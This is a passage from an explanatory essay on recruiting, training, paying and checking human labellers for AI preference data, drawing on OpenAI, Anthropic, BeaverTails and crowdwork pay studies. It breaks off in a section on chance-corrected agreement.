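Both projects pooled the experts' and crowd workers' judgements. For each training pair, *ResponseRank* picked one of the four judgements at random, to imitate the usual practice of paying for a single opinion, and tested against the majority choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* gave each of the four judgements an equal vote. Pooling suits research on disagreement, but it does not show whether experts' labels train a better reward model. To find out, someone would have to train one reward model on the experts' choices and another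 on the crowd workers', then test both on answers that neither group had judged.

About 26% of the judgements in the version used for *ResponseRank* were ties, so many of these pairs may contain little for an expert to detect. Expertise should matter more when a labeller needs specialist knowledge to spot a mistake. Even then, one expert may not be enough. *Multimodal RewardBench* paid $250 an hour and still had three people judge each item, then took the majority view.

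### Users as unpaid labellers

A developer can also collect judgements from the people who use its model. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Users supply these judgements for free and in large numbers, and they know what they meant by the question, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that the usual checks do not work, because the company does not control what users ask and cannot make them judge the same pair twice.

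Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from models of different strength. Users who read both should pick the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of cases in which careful readers prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a user picks the stronger model 74% of the time when fully attentive (η = 1), 62% when half attentive (η = 0.5) and 50% when guessing (η = 0). An algorithm uses everyone's choices to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates it for each person. The company can then discard the least attentive users' choices.

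Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users. Each user made 50 choices, some at random and some by following a reward model, which stood in for a careful reader. They then trained language models directly on these choices. Removing the least attentive fifth of users improved the trained model in all four main tests. Its win rate against the starting model rose from 67% to 73% in one test, but only from 67% to 68% in another. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not raise the win rate.

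With fifty choices from each user, the sampling error on one user's rate is about 7 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell a user whose true rate is 62% from one whose true rate is 74%.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation's careless users make only random errors. Real users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them. If the stronger model is also more agreeable, the method would classify these users as attentive and keep their choices. It could also reject someone who reads carefully but has good reasons to prefer the weaker model's plainer answers.

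### Labellers who use chatbots

A labeller can also pass the work to a language model. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on Mechanical Turk had used one when asked to summarise research abstracts. Сизов (2026), in *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* ("Amazon will stop accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk"), notes that the finding raised doubts about the reliability of data from the platform. The share may be quite different for comparisons, because a chatbot saves a lot of time on writing, but a labeller can rush a comparison by clicking on either answer.

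Evidence from the newer vendors is anecdotal. Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. Its spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them using AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (January 2026). Her remark shows that this happens even among people who have passed an interview, but not how often.

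Chatbot use would be hard to detect from agreement rates. Labellers who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same answers, and if it gets the gold questions right, they will pass those too. The chatbot's biases would then enter the data as systematic errors, even though the developer had paid for human judgement.

### The market in 2026

Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005, no longer exists. Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reported that month, and shut it down permanently on 30 September. Amazon also withdrew Mechanical Turk's workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two services companies could use to order labels and human reviews.

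TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that some insurance and travel firms still depended on Mechanical Turk and had to look for a replacement quickly. The shutdown mattered less to the leading AI developers. The Decoder reports that they now tend to use vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply vetted experts.

Mercor has grown especially fast. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, using interviews conducted by AI. It changed direction when AI developers kept asking it to find professionals who could produce training data (科技迷M, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ["Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"], 2026). By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. It also claims to pay contractors more than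 $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026).

The work has changed along with the companies that organise it. 科技迷M explains that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. A financial analysis or an advertisement cannot be checked this way, so developers began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

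One of those professionals, whom the article calls Katya, had lost content marketing work to AI. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a thorough list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Criteria make a labeller's reasoning visible, so a reviewer can question and correct them. A comparison records only the choice. But an error in a criterion affects the score of every answer that developers mark against it, while a wrong choice in a comparison spoils only one data point.

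Katya did not know whose model she was training or what the project was for. Managers referred only to "the client". The project stopped two days after she joined, and the company soon cancelled it. Her next job was to grade conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This is one person's account, but it suggests that even when labellers are professionals, hiring them through a vendor can leave them and the research team knowing little about each other.

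Other workers describe similar problems. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) covers several of these companies, including Mercor, Surge and DataAnnotation, and reports brief training, cuts to the time allowed for tasks and withheld pay. These conditions could easily lead to worse labels, but the complaints are about how the companies treat workers and do not measure data quality. The better-documented failures are older, such as those at Scale during OpenAI's 2019 project.

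The vendors' own evidence of quality is mostly about whom they hire. According to Bianet, Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. More applicants would lower that rate even if the hiring standard stayed the same. Mercor pays $250 for each successful referral, which Mint reports has contributed to a flood of job posts on LinkedIn.

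## Selecting, training and talking with labellers

In the 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers trained and managed the labellers themselves, work they had left to Scale AI in the 2019 project. Vendors still helped to find the roughly 80 contractors.

The main test for labellers also changed, from agreement with Scale's trusted labellers in 2019 to agreement with the researchers in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues define the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

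### From first comparisons to a trained team

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same task and discussed the cases on which they disagreed before drafting instructions for a larger group. Each disagreement helped show what the instructions needed to cover. If a few trial labellers had kept choosing copied summaries in 2019, the team might have added a rule about copying before collecting the main data.

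The 2020 instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance: essence (how well the summary represents the post), clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers warned that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another and that labellers would learn to do this through practice and feedback. The instructions included a worked comparison and a table explaining Reddit slang. For news articles, the researchers told labellers to care less about flowing sentences, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

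New labellers then did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The explanation matters because a labeller who learns only that an answer was wrong can't tell whether they missed an invented detail or noticed it and gave it too little weight. The researchers kept labellers who met minimum standards for agreement and speed. They paid by the hour, so the speed requirement presumably protected them against very slow work.

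The researchers stayed in contact with labellers after the main labelling began. Labellers could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours for them and occasionally had one-to-one video calls about points of disagreement. Some comparisons went to several labellers, which let the researchers find disputed cases and show them to the people involved. Good labellers stayed for the whole project, and the researchers dismissed the weakest.

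The team collected almost 65,000 comparisons for training, an average of about 800 per contractor, so correcting one person's habit early could improve hundreds of labels. The fast turnaround in 2019 had left little time for such corrections.

On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The project introduced its new methods together, so this figure cannot separate the effects of the training, the dismissals and the chat room. Discussion may help, since the researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. However, people who discuss one comparison and come closer to agreeing on it may still disagree about the next.

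OpenAI kept much of this approach in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A second labeller often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could reply. Labellers and researchers also exchanged feedback over the chat service Slack. Letting the first labeller reply is a useful safeguard, because the reviewer may have misread the text.

### Describing a summary before seeing the post

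In the 2020 project, labellers wrote down what they understood each of two summaries to mean before comparing them. Stiennon and colleagues call these descriptions "naive interpretations". Labellers wrote them without seeing the original post, so they were in the position of the intended reader, who has only the summary.

One of the project's comparisons shows an error this can catch. A vet's assistant writes on Reddit that fleas in the area have become resistant to the usual treatments, and names several products the family has tried, including Frontline, Advantage and dish soap. One model's summary ends by asking whether anyone has experience with "any of the listed products", but the only product it mentions is a drug called Comfortis. A labeller who had just read the post would know which products the question referred to and might not notice that the summary left them out. Someone reading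 the summary first would have to write that the question was unclear.

The same summary also says that fleas are becoming resistant to Comfortis, but the post describes it as the only thing that has worked. The labeller cannot catch this mistake during the naive interpretation, because the claim makes sense without the post. The labeller finds it in the next step, when the post appears.

The exercise may also have made the 2019 shortcut harder to use, since labellers had to read for meaning before they had a source text to match against. Stiennon and colleagues found the exercise helpful for revealing ambiguities, but did not measure how much it improved the labels.

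### When a written rule settles a disagreement

Even careful labellers disagree when each summary has a different fault. In another post from the project, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help. She is also struggling to organise her bridal party.

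Summary A reports that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. According to Stiennon and colleagues, A is inaccurate because she never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but misses the general point. (They picked this case from ten disputed comparisons because it shows the conflict so clearly.)

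The order of the six qualities favours A, because essence ranks above accuracy. But the instructions left room for judgement, so a labeller could honestly decide that the invented doubt was the worse fault.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an explicit rule for how labellers on OpenAI's InstructGPT project should weigh truthfulness against helpfulness in the final evaluations. They were usually to prefer the more truthful output, but could prefer the less truthful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about something high-stakes such as therapy or medical advice.

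Summary A meets all three conditions. It is only slightly inaccurate, since she dreads the shopping trip even if she hasn't said she might cancel it. It is much more helpful than B, which never mentions a wedding and would leave a reader wondering what the post was about. The stakes are also low. A labeller who had chosen B for its accuracy would therefore have to switch to A. Labellers might still disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly", but a researcher can answer those narrower questions with examples.

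A clear rule makes labels more consistent even when the rule is not what the researchers ultimately want. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. Labellers who followed the training instructions perfectly would have favoured a useful answer to a harmful request, so better recruitment could not have corrected the problem.

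### InstructGPT's screening test

InstructGPT's labellers had a broader job than the summarisation team. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted anything from story ideas to summaries, and some prompts were about sensitive subjects. For each prompt, labellers scored several outputs from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about them (such as whether an output gave harmful advice), and ranked them from best to worst.

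OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It wanted people who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so it gave candidates a four-part test.

| Part | What candidates did | How researchers judged it | Approximate cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
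| Ranking | Ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Writing | Wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer | Average score from the researchers | 6 out of 7 |
| Range | Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | The range covered by the team as a whole | None |

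The last part relied on candidates' own assessment because, for legal reasons, OpenAI could not choose contractors by demographic group. The researchers worked from anonymised results and used the cut-offs as a guide, but made the final selection by judgement.

Flexible cut-offs make sense for a short test. If a candidate would agree with the researchers on 75% of comparisons in the long run, chance alone would put their score on a 50-comparison test below 69% or above 81% about a third of the time. A strict pass mark would therefore reject some candidates who were as good as others who passed.

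The researchers gave the selected labellers much the same support as in 2020, with an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task and a chat room for questions. They also revised the instructions when labellers found them confusing. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, all 19 labellers who responded agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Only about half the team responded, and satisfied labellers may have been more likely to do so.

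### The labellers who skipped the test

OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These "held-out" labellers produced no training data. They helped OpenAI test whether InstructGPT had learned preferences that other people shared or only those of the labellers who trained it.

The held-out labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened group, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At first sight, the screening test seems to have reduced agreement.

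But three of the test's four parts were about sensitive material, and the ranking part measured agreement with the researchers rather than with one another. OpenAI also wanted a team that understood a range of groups, and such a team might well disagree more often. Agreement also depends on the type of work. If the held-out labellers saw pairs with a more obvious winner, that alone would have made them agree more often.

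High agreement within a group can also come from a shared mistake, as apparently happened in 2019. A fairer test of screening would be to have both groups judge the same outputs and compare each group's choices with those of the researchers.

The held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, at about the same rate as the screened labellers did. This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not simply adapted to the quirks of 40 people. The result is a weak test of the labellers, because the difference in quality was so large that labellers in the main evaluation preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. People with quite different standards could agree that InstructGPT was better and still disagree about which of two good answers was better.

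In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out labellers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Since accuracy fell by less than three points, the models had evidently learned preferences that were common across the team.

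This experiment used the project's own training labellers, so it does not show how well a reward model would predict the choices of people who had not taken the screening test. OpenAI also did not train a model on the unscreened group's labels, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether screening was worth the effort. Screening may have helped most with sensitive prompts, where a good answer requires tact, but these made up only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, so such a benefit would barely change overall agreement rates.

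### BeaverTails: better criteria through a vendor

OpenAI's researchers dealt with labellers directly, but a team at Peking University achieved a large improvement without doing so. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which labellers judged answers to provocative questions for safety and helpfulness. A Chinese vendor, AIJet Data, recruited and managed the labellers.

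AIJet chose 70 labellers from about 200 candidates. All 70 had passed a national English exam and scored at least 90% on a test based on the researchers' answers. The researchers paid more than the usual market rate so that they could insist on good qualifications. Even so, they rejected every batch of work for the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for several meetings in person.

The researchers concluded that the criteria were too simple. Labellers had to decide whether an answer was safe, then rank it against others for helpfulness and harmlessness, all in one pass. Labellers and researchers disagreed about what counted as safe, including whether a factual mistake made an answer harmful and how a model should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The rankings depended on the safety labels, so errors in those labels made much of the ranking data unusable.

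The team split the task into two stages. In the first, labellers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. They could call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the second, labellers received the answers with their safety labels and ranked them separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and the model gives detailed steps in one answer and refuses in another. If asked which answer is better, one labeller might choose the steps because they answer the question, and another might choose the refusal because the steps are dangerous. Under the BeaverTails instructions, labellers can record both judgements because they rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The steps rank higher for helpfulness, which ignores law and morality, and the refusal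 ranks higher for harmlessness, where an unsafe answer can never rank above a safe one.

Over two months, agreement in the quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage design with an increase of about 15%, but do not say whether they mean percentage points. The total rise was about 25 points between the midpoints of the two ranges, so the two-stage design would account for about three fifths of it if the 15% means points, or about two fifths if it means 15% of the starting rate.

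Better recruitment probably doesn't explain the rest, because the labellers had passed their test before the work began, although AIJet could have replaced some of the weaker ones later. Practice, rejected batches and conversation are more plausible explanations. AIJet trained the labellers, collected their questions and discussed them with the researchers almost every day in April and May. The labellers' questions could therefore reach the researchers quickly and be answered, even though the two groups had no direct contact.

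The new format may also have made agreement easier. Most answers have nothing to do with animal abuse, for example, so two people will nearly always agree on that category. If the checks counted each category separately, agreement would rise even if nobody's judgement had improved.

In the finished dataset, labellers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. The last two figures are close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its lightly supervised labellers. The 14 categories seem to have helped labellers agree on what was unsafe, but not on which of two answers was better.

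### Three layers of checking

For BeaverTails, AIJet's quality team reviewed every item in a batch after a labeller finished it, and the researchers then inspected at least 10% of the items. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They could reject a batch only after at least two of them had inspected it, so one person's unusual opinion was not enough.

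Ji and colleagues considered complete agreement between labellers and researchers unrealistic and too expensive for the vendor, so they did not demand it. They also worried that demanding it would add more of the researchers' own biases to the data. A labeller who must match the researchers every time has a reason to guess what they want, even when an honest disagreement would be informative.

Inspecting only a sample keeps the cost down but lets some poor work through. If the researchers checked 100 items per batch, a batch with a true agreement rate of 85% would still pass about one time in ten, and a batch at exactly 90% would fail about four times in ten. AIJet's full review was therefore important, although AIJet had a commercial interest in getting batches accepted.

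Showing reviewers the labeller's choice can also raise the agreement rate, because a reviewer who would have picked answer B on their own may still accept a preference for A as reasonable. That could help explain why batches passed at around 90% while labellers working independently agreed on little more than 60% of preferences.

A sister project, Safe RLHF, used the same three layers and the same 90% threshold. Its researchers considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork but chose a local company because they could sign a legal agreement with it and meet its staff in person. They found in early discussions that labellers struggled to judge helpfulness separately from harmlessness, since people do not normally separate the two. In response, the team wrote one guide for classifying harms and another for ranking answers.

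### Onboarding at large vendors in 2025

Workers at large vendors describe a much less supportive process. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which their training had been inadequate.

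This figure probably overstates the problem. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints may have been keener to take part. The survey also covered search-quality raters and content moderators, not only people who judge chatbot answers. But every InstructGPT labeller who answered its own survey found the instructions clear, and the contrast is large enough to suggest that good onboarding is far from universal.

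High turnover would make the problem worse. Respondents had typically been with their current employer for a year, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. When experienced labellers leave, the vendor loses what they learned from earlier corrections and has to train their replacements. Some respondents were also frustrated that they could not give detailed feedback on the AI tools they were rating, so researchers may never have heard about problems the labellers noticed.

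Some companies may pay labellers less for onboarding than for the work that follows. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes the warning in British job advertisements from Outlier, a platform for AI training work, that "lower rates may apply" during initial project onboarding. A lower rate gives labellers a reason to rush through the instructions when careful reading matters most.

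Other labellers finish onboarding and then have no work. Mindrift, another company that recruits freelancers to train AI, advertised more than 5,770 openings between mid-March and mid-July 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). Many of its workers reported waiting weeks or months for a first task. By then they may have forgotten details of the instructions, or the project's rules may have changed.

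## Hourly pay, piece rates and the incentive to rush

A labeller who is paid a fixed amount per comparison can earn more by reading less. Suppose the rate is $1 and a careful comparison takes four minutes, so the labeller finishes 15 an hour and earns $15. A shortcut that takes one minute, such as always picking the longer answer, raises that to 60 comparisons and $60 an hour. A labeller on a wage of $15 an hour would earn nothing extra by taking the shortcut.

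Hourly pay has the opposite weakness. A labeller can spend ten minutes on a four-minute comparison, or leave the page open and do something else, and the research team pays for the time. Teams guard against this with minimum speeds, trial periods and the threat of dismissal. A minimum speed has to be lenient because a strict one gives labellers a reason to rush.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic paid

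OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project paid labellers by the hour, not by the comparison, and set a minimum speed for new labellers, which gave some protection against slow work. Hourly pay suited the way this team worked because labellers on a piece rate would have lost money by taking care over their naive interpretations or stopping to ask a question in the chat room.

Anthropic used both hourly pay and piece rates to collect data for its 2022 assistant. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per task, which Bai and colleagues say "incentivized quicker conversations". The team found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. It kept using both platforms because the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. The team didn't test the effect of pay in an experiment, and the workers on the two platforms may have differed in other ways.

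Per-task pay also meant that slow software cut workers' earnings. For part of the project, the model wrote several replies at each turn, usually 16, and a reward model chose which ones to show. Workers told the researchers that these conversations took longer, and Anthropic, which aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, raised the price per task. It also often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems. An hourly wage would have made both adjustments unnecessary.

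### A direct test of the payment method

Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), tested payment methods with 356 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at graphs of the brightness of distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star causes a small dip in the graph, and workers drew a box around any dip they noticed. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs so they could check the answers.

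In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned workers to be paid a fixed sum per graph, per minute or per box, and used a pilot study to set rates that would give similar hourly earnings.

| Payment | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Boxes that were correct | Dips found | Time inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 9.7% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 14.9% |
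| 1.97 cents per box | $4.80 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 10.1% |

Workers paid per minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid per graph, and were more accurate on both measures. Some of that extra time was idle, but they still spent about 50% longer when inactive periods were excluded. To limit abuse, the study required workers to spend at least five seconds on each graph and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity.

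The extra care cost money, since a graph cost about 4.6 cents at the per-minute rate and 3.3 cents at the per-graph rate. For the price of five slower answers, the researchers could have bought seven faster ones. Extra answers would help average out random slips, but they don't help much if nearly all workers overlook the same thing, and workers on per-graph pay found the smallest share of dips on the hardest graphs.

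Workers paid per box drew roughly 40% more boxes per graph than the others, and more of their boxes were wrong. They may not have been cheating, since Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that workers paid this way might subconsciously "see" more planets because many of the graphs are ambiguous. Comparisons of model outputs are often ambiguous too, so a payment rule that favoured one kind of answer could bias even honest labellers.

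Piece rates can work well when bad work is easy to catch. Mao and colleagues cite research on Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens, where productivity rose by 44% after a switch from hourly wages to piece rates. The company had a policy that discouraged careless work, and a driver is likely to notice a badly fitted windscreen. Careless labelling is harder to catch because a careless comparison looks the same as a careful one.

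### Whether more money buys better work

A team could also keep paying by the piece but raise the rate. In a 2009 experiment, Mason and Watts paid people to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. They assigned people to one of three pay levels without telling them. According to Mao and colleagues, people on higher pay completed more tasks but did them no better. One possible reason is that people who earn more also come to think their work is worth more, and so feel no better rewarded.

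In *Crowd IQ* (2012), Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an IQ test and found that performance did not rise steadily with pay. Workers with a good reputation on the platform did better than those with a poor one.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, did find that higher pay improved the work. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base rate of 50 cents each to find them. Some workers could earn a further $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. On average they found 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each. The workers with a target cost $0.97 on average, because only some of them reached it. (Both improvements only just passed the usual test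 of statistical significance.)

Ho and colleagues suggest that people worked harder for money they were supposed to get anyway because they weren't sure of getting it. On Mechanical Turk, a customer could reject work, which left the worker with no pay and a lower approval rating, so workers had more to lose on a better-paid task. The researchers tested this by promising some workers payment if they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with the promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

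This could also explain the 2009 result. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in that experiment may have given people a clearer idea of what counted as acceptable work, so higher pay gave them less reason to do more than that.

A 5-cent bonus made no visible difference, but across the amounts tested, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar offered. Bonuses improved the work when the target was anywhere from 25% to 75% of the mistakes that others found. A target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

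Bonuses had no significant overall effect when workers copied out handwriting or transcribed speech in heavy accents. On those tasks, people who spent longer were no more accurate. In proofreading, workers found on average 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot at a fixed price to see whether people who take longer do better work. If they don't, a bonus is probably a waste of money.

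Comparing model outputs probably involves both kinds of work. A labeller who rereads the source will find more invented facts, and a bonus could encourage rereading. But whether an invented fact is worse than a missing one depends mostly on what the researchers want, which a labeller can't learn by rereading the source.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A company cannot see how carefully each labeller reads, so it cannot pay for careful reading directly. It sees only whether the labeller chose answer A or B, and someone who guesses will pick the right one half the time. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the company) depends on the effort of an agent (the labeller) but observes only a noisy signal of it.

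Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply this theory to preference labels. In one version of their model, labellers behave like the partly attentive users in Cai and Li's: they read carefully on a share θ of comparisons and guess on the rest. Each labeller chooses θ to make the following as large as possible on average:

U = G(w) − E(θ)

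In this expression, w is the payment, G(w) is what that money is worth to the labeller, and E(θ) is the burden of the effort. The company pays a base sum, plus a bonus if the labeller does well enough on a set of gold questions.

Suppose a labeller earns a bonus for getting two gold questions right, and a careful reader gets each one right 95% of the time. Someone who always reads carefully will earn the bonus about 90% of the time, and someone who always guesses will earn it 25% of the time. If the bonus is half the base payment, careful reading raises expected pay by about a third of the base payment, so a labeller who doesn't think the extra effort is worth that much is better off guessing.

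More gold questions let the company measure labellers' accuracy more precisely, but labellers can adapt. If there are 200 gold questions and the pass mark is 80%, someone who could score 95% can ease off until they score a little above 80% and still be fairly sure of the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this, the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half. If labellers did not adapt, the uncertainty about who should pass would fall exponentially.

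Real labellers may be less calculating than this. Many workers in Mao and colleagues' experiment stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work. Some were afraid it would be rejected, but others seem to have cared about giving the researchers good data.

### Bonuses tied to gold questions

A gold question has to have an answer that careful people agree on, or the company will withhold bonuses from labellers who merely have different tastes. It should also look like the rest of the work, so that labellers can't save their attention for it. Liu and colleagues find suitable questions with an existing reward model. From the scores of the two answers, they calculate p̂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first one. They then measure how certain the prediction is:

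c = 2 · |1/2 − p̂|

A pair with p̂ at 99% gets a certainty of 0.98, and a pair at 55% gets 0.10. The pairs with the highest certainty become gold questions, preferably after experts review them. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the most certain tenth of the reward model's predictions matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time.

The expert check matters because a reward model can give a wrong answer a high score with high confidence. If it has learned to favour long answers, some gold questions may have the longer answer marked as correct only because it is longer, and labellers who always choose the longer answer would then earn the bonus.

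Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person was asked to choose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the other comparisons. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, as in the attention checks common in surveys. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus of half the base payment.

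| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven: both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven: at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types helped to identify less accurate people, and the ordinary-looking questions seem to have done it better. But the gaps differ by only about four points, and each version had only 45 participants. With seven questions per person, one mistake changes someone's accuracy by 14 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The seven questions were also fairly easy, because the researchers used only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%.

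The experiment does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to everyone. To measure its effect, they would have needed a group with no bonus, as in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment. That earlier result is encouraging, but finding spelling mistakes is much more clear-cut than choosing between two answers.

Some projects cannot easily use gold questions. Anthropic's labellers each judged replies in their own conversations with the models, and the models changed often, so Bai and colleagues could not easily give everyone the same test.

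A team could avoid writing gold questions by paying labellers for matching one another. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. This rule would be risky for preference labels. If it had applied in 2019, when many labellers seem to have favoured copied text, a labeller who preferred a better summary would have earned more by choosing the copied one.

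### When an hourly wage acts like a piece rate

A vendor can advertise an hourly wage and still give labellers a reason to rush by capping the paid time per task. Suppose it pays $20 an hour, for at most 15 minutes per task. A labeller who needs 25 minutes to check an answer properly earns $5 for the task, or $12 an hour. If the vendor cuts the limit to 10 minutes, the same work earns $3.33, or $8 an hour.

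Labellers who finish a task within the paid time limit still earn an hourly wage, so they gain nothing by going faster. They have a reason to rush when a task would take longer than the limit, such as a long answer with many claims to check, because a careful labeller isn't paid for the extra reading.

Workers in Bianet's 2026 report complain of withheld pay and cuts to the time allowed for tasks. But Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and blamed other workers who "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about not getting paid.

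None of these accounts measures label quality. Tighter limits probably make labels worse, since Mao and colleagues' workers were much less accurate when they had a reason to hurry. The effect of withheld pay is harder to predict. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, the fear of not getting paid seems to have made people more careful, but they were doing one short task for a customer they might never work for again. Over a longer project, good labellers who lose pay without knowing why may leave.

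A vendor could measure the effect of a time limit fairly cheaply by randomly assigning tasks a shorter or longer limit, mixing the same gold questions into both groups, and comparing the error rates, especially on the questions that take longest to read.

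## Measuring label quality: agreement, gold questions and repeated judgements

Gold questions can expose a labeller who rushes, but only if someone knows the right answers. Most comparisons of model outputs have no known right answer, so research teams judge labels by checking a labeller's choices against other people's or against the same labeller's choices on another day.

### Agreement after allowing for chance

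An agreement rate means little without the rate that guessing would give. Two people who click at random agree half the time when they choose between two summaries, but only a quarter of the time when they choose among four. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides by the largest gain over chance that anyone could have made:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

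The result is 1 for two people who always agree and 0 for two who agree only as often as guessers would. Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, has the same form but estimates chance agreement from how often each person picks each option. If the answers appear in random order, the two measures are usually close.

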